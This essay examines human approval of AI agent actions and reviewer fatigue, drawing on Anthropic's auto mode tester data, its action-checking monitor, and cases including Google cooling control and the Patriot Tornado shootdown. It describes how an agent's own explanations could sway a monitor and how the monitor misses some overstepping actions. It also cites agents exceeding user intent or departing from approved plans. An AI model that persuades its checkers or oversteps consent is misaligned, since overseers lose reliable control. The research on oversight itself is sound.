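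Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The obvious explanation is loss of attention, because people who have approved dozens of sound requests expect the next one to be sound too. Testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so they could account for part of the drop. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the timing of the planted command at random. Fatigue within the session cannot be the main problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start.

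The testers had little reason to read closely because they were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects. The loss they could avoid by catching an error (L in the earlier formula for when inspection is worthwhile) was close to zero. Developers with their own files at stake might refuse more often. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

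Anthropic reports no refusal rate for the sound commands in the study, so we can't tell poor judgment from a general readiness to approve. If the testers refused sound commands at the 3% rate of real users, their 13.6% refusal rate for harmful ones gives a sensitivity (d') of roughly 0.8 and a threshold (c) of roughly 1.5. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who saw a short description of each request, had a d' of 1.26 and a c of 0.75. On this estimate, the testers were somewhat worse at telling harmful requests from sound ones and much readier to approve. On average, half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, while the testers saw one planted command in a whole session. The comparison is only a rough guide because the people and commands differed.

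The study also did not vary the explanation. Unlike the request to send the invoice file, the planted commands were plainly dangerous, so the command itself gave enough reason to refuse. A longer explanation would not have helped a tester who had not read the command, though a prominent warning might have. The 13.6% figure is therefore not evidence that better prompts wouldn't help.

Past approvals do not prove that a system is safe. Suppose that 1% of an agent's commands are harmful, and that a reviewer approves 86.4% of the harmful ones and 97% of the sound ones. Of the commands this reviewer approves, 0.89% would still be harmful, which is so close to the original 1% that even thousands of approvals would be almost no evidence of safety.

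Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, and that were at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

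These sessions are weaker evidence than the tester study because users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged, and more harmless flags in auto mode would lower that mode's percentage without preventing any harm. Some manual sessions may have included commands that ran under users' own broad rules, which auto mode sets aside, so for those commands the comparison would be between an automated check and no check.

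Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, one that also lets the agent work longer without interruption, so an independent repeat of the tester study would be valuable. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that these weaknesses are unlikely to reverse it for plainly dangerous commands in long sessions.

### A check that never reads the agent's reasons

According to Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model that checks the agent's actions sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about its own actions, including any explanations, because the agent could otherwise talk the checker into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already implied approval. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions.

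When Anthropic let the checker see the agent's messages and the file contents, it became worse at judging actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A version that saw only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The checker did best when it saw the user's own words and the exact command. Anthropic restored the agent's messages and the file contents at the same time, so the test cannot show which made the checker worse, and the checker was a model, not a person. Even so, the result fits the experiments in which fluent reasons led people to accept wrong answers.

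On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the automated check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history of the code. A human reviewer who wrote the request has an advantage over any automated check because they know what they meant.

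In the August post, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its earlier post, it concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The advice is sound only for such careful reviewers, because an engineer who approved production changes the way the testers approved commands would stop very few of the dangerous ones.

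### Advice that operators carry out themselves

Some operators use AI advice without giving the system any power to act. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has a tool called GridOptions that suggests ways to relieve congestion, which occurs when power lines are due to carry more than they safely can. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe its first version, which covers nine substations in one part of the grid, in *GridOptions Tool*. In the evening, it calculates how different switch settings would change the load on the lines over the following day. For each strategy, the operator sees the highest load in every hour and the number of substations that would have to change, and can then open figures for individual lines and drawings of the switches. Fairly simple strategies often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

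The tool can produce 20 to 30 strategies a day, but operators have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can use it, and a new set every day could overload them. TenneT therefore began with a fixed shortlist, to be revised about once a month after the designers had gone through any new strategies with the operators. Much of the explaining then happens when nothing is urgent, and operators choose among strategies they already know.

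Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, argue that GridOptions reduces both overreliance and underreliance because it gives evidence for and against several options, whereas other tools offer one recommendation to accept or reject. The available user study does not test this claim. For *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) observed all eight senior operators who use GridOptions. Most completed the set tasks without help. The average trust score was 69 out of 100, and the operators differed over how much transparency they needed. Three operators recorded at work sometimes skipped the switch drawings because they already knew which switches to change. None of the tasks included a poor recommendation, so the study did not test whether the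 operators would notice one.

Engineers at Amazon Web Services had a similar arrangement for software faults. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) covers 17 weeks, in which eight engineers took weekly turns handling 232 incident tickets. For each new ticket, an agent searched the team's runbook (its written instructions for handling faults), logs and past tickets. It posted a probable cause, its confidence, the evidence and recommended steps, typically in 36 seconds. The engineers decided what to do. In the second half of the study, the agent also compared its first assessment with what had fixed the fault, and suggested additions to the runbook.

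The engineers liked the agent and wanted to keep it. D'Antonio and Xie also report that incidents took less time to resolve, but their weekly figures do not clearly support this. Tickets from automatic alarms stayed open for an average of 4.2 days in the first half and 4.7 in the second, and the study had no comparison group. The team made 28 runbook updates in the first half and only 21 in the second, even though the agent was then suggesting updates and there were twice as many tickets. Reviewers caught at least one bad suggestion, a step for checking a log file that did not exist. D'Antonio and Xie do not report how often engineers followed wrong advice during an incident, but they warn that people may start to ignore suggestions if too many arrive.

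Published research on such systems rarely covers more than giving advice. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a review of agents for running networks and IT systems, draws on 185 sources up to late August 2026. Of these, 28 directly evaluate a language-model system on this kind of work, and 13 of those 28 describe operational systems. The system could only read data in eight of the 13, and could propose changes or make limited ones in the other five. None of the 13 demonstrated broad closed-loop control, in which a system keeps making changes and checking the results by itself, or tested the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

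The survey also found no study mainly about how people work with an operational agent over a long period. In the studies that involved people, participants judged whether a diagnosis seemed correct or readable, or confirmed that a system had understood their instructions. Nobody measured whether participants came to approve actions by habit or lost the skill to diagnose faults unaided. Companies often describe their internal systems only briefly or not at all, so unpublished records may hold better evidence. The survey recommends that organisations log acceptances, changes, refusals, overrides and emergency bypasses separately, which would reveal much more than a single approval rate.

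### How Google's operators gave up approving each change

Google's data centres are an older example of operators handing over a task. In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended changes to the cooling equipment, which operators vetted and carried out. By August 2018, the system was making the changes itself. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the change began with the operators. They said that the recommendations had taught them better practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but took too much effort to carry out, and they asked whether they could have the energy savings without the manual work.

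Under the new arrangement, the system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and chooses the settings that should use the least energy. That makes 288 decisions a day, more than anyone would want to approve, so the operators set the limits instead. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against the operators' safety constraints. A separate controller at the data centre checks them again. Operators can switch back to the ordinary controls at any time. Google also confined the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

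Gamble and Gao report that the savings grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. These are the companies' own figures, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts that critics had faulted an earlier claim of 40% for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% in later trials at two other facilities. None of these figures measures how well the operators supervised the system.

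Cooling suits this arrangement because temperatures and energy use quickly show whether an action worked, engineers can define dangerous conditions as numbers, and the ordinary controls can take over if something goes wrong. Balancing a power grid is similar in some ways. Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, lets an AI tool activate balancing power automatically while its staff keep an overview. A rollback that deletes another team's work has none of these advantages, because no sensor detects the loss.

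### Whether understanding leads operators to hand over control

Google's operators stopped approving each change after working with the system's recommendations, and learning from them, for up to two years. They said they wanted to stop because of the effort of carrying out the recommendations, and they might have asked to do so even if they had understood the system less well. Their decision therefore doesn't show that understanding a system makes people willing to let it act.

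*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that not understanding a tool can discourage people from using it. In the study, 20 students solved programming tasks with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code for the user to accept, and with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs code by itself. All of them used Copilot regularly, and none had used a coding agent. They completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. For correct solutions, the agent also halved the time they had to spend, from 25.1 minutes to 12.5. Yet they tended to prefer Copilot for future work.

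Limited understanding seems to be part of the reason the students were hesitant. Eleven of the 20 said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though the overall preference on this question was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). They wanted a quick way to see what the agent had done and why. One asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file and told it to explain. Another found that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes. The students also complained that the agent was slow and did more than they had asked, so the study does not show how much a better explanation would have reduced their hesitancy. Chen and colleagues ran the study in spring 2025 with people new to agents, and experienced users may be less hesitant.

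Claude Code usage suggests that people sometimes hand over control without understanding the system any better. Before Anthropic made auto mode the default, users began a quarter of interactive sessions with approval prompts turned off. They may have learned that the agent was reliable, or they may just have been tired of clicking.

No study has measured how well operators understand a system and then tracked how much control they give it. The cases suggest that understanding affects which tasks people are willing to hand over, and that the number of requests affects how soon they do it. TenneT's operators make a few decisions the evening before, so they have time to study each one. Someone who faces hundreds of prompts a day has a strong reason to stop reading them, however good the explanations are. Operators say they want to widen a system's permissions gradually as it proves reliable,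 but fatigue can lead them to do so before it has.

### Approving plans and limits instead of single actions

Anthropic and Google responded to this pressure by asking people to make fewer, larger decisions. A person approves a plan or sets limits, and software checks each action against that plan or those limits. In the network example, the engineer might let the system reroute traffic whenever the backup link would stay below 90% of its capacity, but require approval for every rollback.

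The best argument for this arrangement is that it saves human attention for the cases that need it. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, 10 of them harmful. An engineer who is prompted for every command has to find those 10 among the 1,000. A check that blocks 89% of harmful commands and 0.4% of sound ones, the rates Anthropic found in two separate tests, would stop about nine harmful commands and four sound ones. If the engineer reviewed only those 13, most would deserve a refusal, and reading an explanation of each would be worth the time. In auto mode, however, the agent usually looks for another route by itself after a block. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

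A limit also applies equally to the first action and the five-hundredth. The engineer can set it before packets start dropping, when there is time to ask other teams what they need.

With this arrangement, one of the 10 harmful commands still gets through, and nobody now has a chance to see it. The testers approved 86% of dangerous commands and auto mode allowed 11%, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than with the testers. That seems unlikely for the same work. But agents that run unattended for hours do more work, and people may take longer to notice the damage.

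Plans and limits also depend on someone foreseeing the problem. Approving a plan does not help if the agent departs from it, as it did in the invoice example. In Yan's experiment, writing rules in advance did not protect people better. A 39% rejection rate does not prove that people judge plans well, and users might reject far fewer if plans arrived as often as permission prompts do now.

Operators who stop seeing individual actions may also lose the knowledge they need to set good limits. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* warns that long periods of correct operation can leave people unaware of the system's state and slow to intervene. It suggests that operators regularly practice running the system by hand. The warning is plausible, but nobody has yet followed operators of language-model agents long enough to test it.

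The case for limits is therefore strongest for frequent, reversible actions with measurable results. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, not treating success in one class as evidence about another, and permanently requiring approval for a set of actions. A hundred good reroutes would not count as evidence about whether the system should perform rollbacks without approval. Like Sterz and colleagues, Jarmak considers a review a control only if a refusal prevents the action.

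## Who is held responsible after an operator approves

An approval attaches one person's name to an action that many people helped produce, which makes that person the easiest to identify if the action does harm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame the operator for failures the operator had little control over. She borrows the term from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, because the nearest human takes the blame and the system still looks sound.

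### How blame reaches the nearest person

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission later recommended better design of the controls but still concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

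A 2015 Tesla proposal comes closer to approval before action. Its cars would change lanes by themselves only after the driver approved the change with the turn signal. Elish points out that Tesla emphasised the software's autonomy elsewhere but left the driver with all the responsibility.

Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain, and investigators had spent months tracing the fault before the accidents became public. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. She bases her argument on selected cases and news coverage, mainly American, so it shows how blame can be misplaced without establishing how often this happens.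 She also leaves legal liability aside.

### One minute to decide

An operator who is free to refuse a recommendation may still have little control. For example, on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is an air-defence system that classifies objects on its radar, and in this case the battery's crew had to decide whether to fire.

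The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew's radar showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

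The battery crew lacked several facts that counted against firing. The computer's criteria for recognising these missiles covered types from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The battery had not loaded the codes for one form of identification that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's other identification reply, which was encrypted, had failed, probably because of a power fault that the aircraft's crew did not know about. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew could not see the wider air traffic. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

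An accurate explanation of the classification might have made the crew more likely to fire. "It is heading for you, its flight matches the profile, and it has not identified itself as friendly" would have been true, and every part of it supports firing. The crew needed to know how unreliable the classification was. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of the system's human factors, reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but this information never reached operators' training.

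They also needed to know how rare real missiles were. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 30-day campaign, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. US Patriot crews fired on two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights, but those two mistakes were 18% of the 11 engagements.

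The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules for firing, the crew's training, and flight route planning. It found that the crew had followed the rules. The US investigation found no negligence by the crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

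Some early attention went to the operators. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports a briefing that listed a weakness in their skills but attributed it to 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles. A general then asked Hawley's team to look into the operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley traced both to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The crews reacted quickly and trusted the system, as the Army had trained them to do.

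The case therefore fits Elish's idea only partly, because the crew had little real control but the official inquiries did not put the blame on them. Those inquiries had witness statements, the Tornado's data recorder and more than a year to work. An engineer whose rollback deletes another team's configuration is unlikely to get an investigation of that kind.

### How many options it takes to feel responsible

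Faas and colleagues tested how the number of available actions affects an operator's sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. In every video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six listed actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available or greyed out the least suitable, leaving four, two or one. In the tenth video every action led to a crash, and participants then answered questions about who was responsible.

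People with only one available action made better and faster decisions in the first nine videos, which is unsurprising because the AI had already chosen for them. They also felt less responsible for the crash, saw a weaker link between their decision and the outcome, and felt they had understood the situation less well. But they did not hold the developer more responsible.

Giving people two options was enough to restore their feeling of responsibility. They felt about as responsible as people with six, and were no more accurate. A designer could therefore add a second option, lose the gain in accuracy, and still get an operator who feels responsible for the result. Faas and colleagues warn against creating this feeling by adding options that could not help. Everyone in the experiment could reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing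 would not have saved the drone.

A prompt with only Approve and Deny buttons may put an engineer in much the same position. If denying the rollback just leaves customers without a connection, the engineer has one useful action. An option to reroute the traffic now and leave the configuration until morning would give them a real choice.

Faas and colleagues measured how responsible participants felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. The participants were new to the task and faced no real consequences. The researchers varied the number of options and gave nobody an explanation, so the results do not show whether explanations would have made people with one option feel more responsible.

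### Whether accountability makes people check

An operator who expects to answer for a decision might check it more carefully. People often follow an automated aid's wrong recommendations, as Skitka reports in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a study for NASA. In a simulated flight task, 40 students worked with an aid that they knew sometimes made mistakes. They also knew that their gauges were always right. Six times, the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted. The students followed it 3.9 times on average, and only one never did.

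In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The effect therefore seems to depend on what people have to answer for. An engineer whose manager asks only how quickly the network recovered has little extra reason to check a rollback.

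The effect is less clear among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant improvement when they imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, except among students the researchers held accountable.

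Telling people that they are responsible may not make them check a system's output more thoroughly. *Check the box!* (2023) distinguishes responsibility, the duty to complete a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision. In its experiment, people chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Those who had read about the system's errors checked its output more thoroughly, while those who had read about their own responsibility did not. This suggests that telling operators how often the system's past diagnoses were wrong would help more than warning them "You are responsible for this change."

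Holding operators accountable also doesn't make a hard check easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If an organisation holds engineers accountable but gives them no quick way to find out what a rollback will delete, they may become more anxious but refuse few additional recommendations.

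### How other people divide the blame

Experiments on how people divide blame between a human and an AI have produced conflicting results. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) compared teams of two humans with teams of a human and an AI that did identical work. When something went wrong, people held the human more responsible if the teammate was an AI. The paper's explanation is that people doubt an AI is truly autonomous, so they assign responsibility to the human, whom they do see as autonomous.

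In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), the 50 participants judged the AI more severely than its user on every measure, and thought it better able to foresee the harm (68 against 38). In that story, the user had done something innocuous and the AI's contribution broke a moral norm. This is compatible with the earlier result if people mainly blame whoever seems to have made the wrong choice. An operator who approves a harmful proposal has made a choice of their own, so the earlier result is probably the better guide to how others will judge them.

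Following an AI adviser's advice shifts little responsibility from the decision-maker to the AI. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025) asked people to divide responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser, with higher scores placing more of it on the adviser. When the decision-maker followed selfish advice, human advisers scored 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7. The difference is statistically significant but very small.

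The few experiments that varied explanations do not settle whether explaining a recommendation shifts blame onto the person who approves it. Simple explanations of an algorithm's decisions did not change how much laypeople blamed the algorithm, its designers or its users. People blamed both developers and users more when the explanation was openly discriminatory, for example because it cited gender. In another experiment, people used an app to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, then read about a fictional poisoning caused by the app's mistake. They blamed the AI less when it had explained its recommendations.

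The discriminatory explanations come closest to an operator's situation. Once the system has displayed a bad reason for its recommendation, a user who goes ahead can no longer say that nothing looked wrong. But someone who reads about an accident already knows how it ended, so the warning may look much plainer to them than it did to an engineer who saw it among fifty other requests. When the system was far more capable than the user, observers can also overestimate how much the user contributed, and so blame someone who was right to trust it.

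### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on companies and few on the person who oversees a system. Three of its articles bear directly on approval, and they apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

| Article | Main duty falls on | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider, which develops the system | A system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, with instructions that cover its accuracy, its limits and how to oversee it |
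| 14 | The provider, with some measures left to the deployer | People who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitoring of the system; logs kept for at least six months |

Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it, especially when the system makes recommendations. None of the three articles expressly requires a reason for each recommendation, so a provider might comply by providing good instructions, training and supporting evidence instead. Article 26 requires that overseers have authority, which also addresses Olson's "double bind" of responsibility without power.

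High-risk systems include safety components used in managing critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The term "safety component" narrows this category considerably. A system that protects people or equipment on a power grid may qualify, but one that proposes a router rollback may not, even if thousands of customers depend on the router. Most coding agents also fall outside the category.

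The duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from the original date of 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, lists critical infrastructure among the systems that now have until December 2027.

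A company that supplies an automated score can be held responsible even when a human makes the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Data protection law restricts such decisions, so a company whose scores are used this way cannot leave compliance to the lender.

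This is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone because it moves responsibility from the person who signs back towards the maker of the recommendation. It covers only automated decisions that use personal data and significantly affect an individual, so it would apply to April's job application but not to a rollback.

Aviation guidance deals more directly with what operators see. In its 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to design explanations that let users judge whether a decision or action is appropriate, and to time those explanations according to the urgency of the situation. This standard is more useful than a general demand for transparency because developers can test it by planting unsuitable proposals and counting how often users reject them. The guidance does not bind developers as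 a regulation would.

### What an approval record has to hold

Nobody can apply these standards after an accident without knowing what the operator faced. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends an auditable chain that runs from the source data through the recommendation, the decision and the action to its effects, with an entry for each handoff between agents. For an approval, the record needs at least five things:

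| What to record | The Tornado | The router rollback |
|---|---|---|
| What the system proposed | A track classified as an anti-radiation missile | Both exact commands |
| What the operator saw | A symbol, and no reply to the identification query | The prompt as it appeared, including any gaps in the evidence |
| How long they had | About one minute | The time available and the time they took |
| What else they could have done | Hold fire and risk a missile strike | Reroute now and delay the rollback |
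| What followed | The loss of the aircraft and two deaths | Whether the packet loss stopped, and what the other team lost |

An ordinary log might hold only the command, the operator's name and the time of approval. It would identify the person to blame without including any evidence that might excuse them. The AI Act's requirement to keep logs does not fully solve this, because a log of the system's activity may not include what appeared on the operator's screen.

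The system has to save the approval prompt when it appears, because a language model asked months later why it proposed the rollback may give a different explanation from the one the engineer read. The record also has to show what information was missing, since the identification codes that had not been loaded mattered more in the Patriot case than anything on the crew's display.

Judging whether an engineer approved an action carelessly requires knowing both how long the engineer took and how long the system allowed. An approval after four seconds looks careless if the engineer had ten minutes, but unavoidable if the system allowed only five seconds. The number of requests the engineer had already handled also matters, because Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. The list of alternatives shows whether the engineer could realistically have refused. The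 outcome may take weeks to establish if, for example, nobody notices that a configuration was deleted.

### Whether explanations protect operators or expose them

An explanation can protect an operator by leaving evidence of what they relied on. Suppose an engineer approved a recommendation because the prompt falsely stated, "No other team needs this configuration". The engineer can point to that statement, and the investigation can turn to whoever built the system. If the recommendation had come without an explanation, the engineer could say only that the system is usually right.

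The same record can count against the engineer if the explanation was true. Suppose the prompt mentioned the other team's change in the fortieth line of a long justification. The company can then say that the engineer knew about it. Baum and colleagues want explanations to make operators responsible in this way, which is fair if the engineer had time to read the line, could understand it and was free to refuse. Otherwise, the explanation helps the company defend itself but does little for the engineer.

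Showing someone a fact does not ensure that they take it in. Even with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers approved 24% of unsafe requests. A company that assumed its engineers knew every fact they were shown would blame them for a mistake that people often make under good conditions.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that explanations can hide the developers' part in a decision. A system that gives reasons may look like an agent that deserves blame. Explanations may also make people think that patients and others affected by an algorithm have control over it, and designers could then use those affected as scapegoats. The paper calls for binding regulation so that designers cannot escape responsibility. Its argument is about what could happen, and the experiments on blame only partly support it.

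Fear of blame can also change the decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) presented people, including German doctors, with the case of a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy after a doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI system's recommended dose. Following the advice can reduce the doctor's liability. In Kentucky, a lenient recommendation from a sentencing algorithm made a lenient bail decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. One proposed reason is that judges expect to be blamed less for a mistake if they followed the recommendation.

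The formula for the best threshold in the first section shows what this does to approvals:

required ratio = (sound proposals ÷ harmful proposals) × (cost of refusing a sound one ÷ cost of approving a harmful one)

In the first section's example, there were nine sound proposals for every harmful one, and a harmful approval was nine times as bad as a mistaken refusal, so the ratio was 9 × 1/9 = 1. Suppose the engineer thinks mainly about blame, and that having followed the system halves the blame for a harmful approval, while having overruled it doubles the blame for a mistaken refusal. The ratio becomes 9 × 2/4.5 = 4, so the engineer approves proposals they have good reason to refuse. A fluent explanation makes this worse because it gives the engineer a justification to repeat afterwards.

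Punishing operators for every harmful approval would push them to refuse sound repairs. A fairer rule would judge both approvals and refusals by whether they were reasonable, given what the operator saw and the time they had. Under that rule, an operator who delayed a sound rollback for an hour to ask another team about it would not be punished for waiting.
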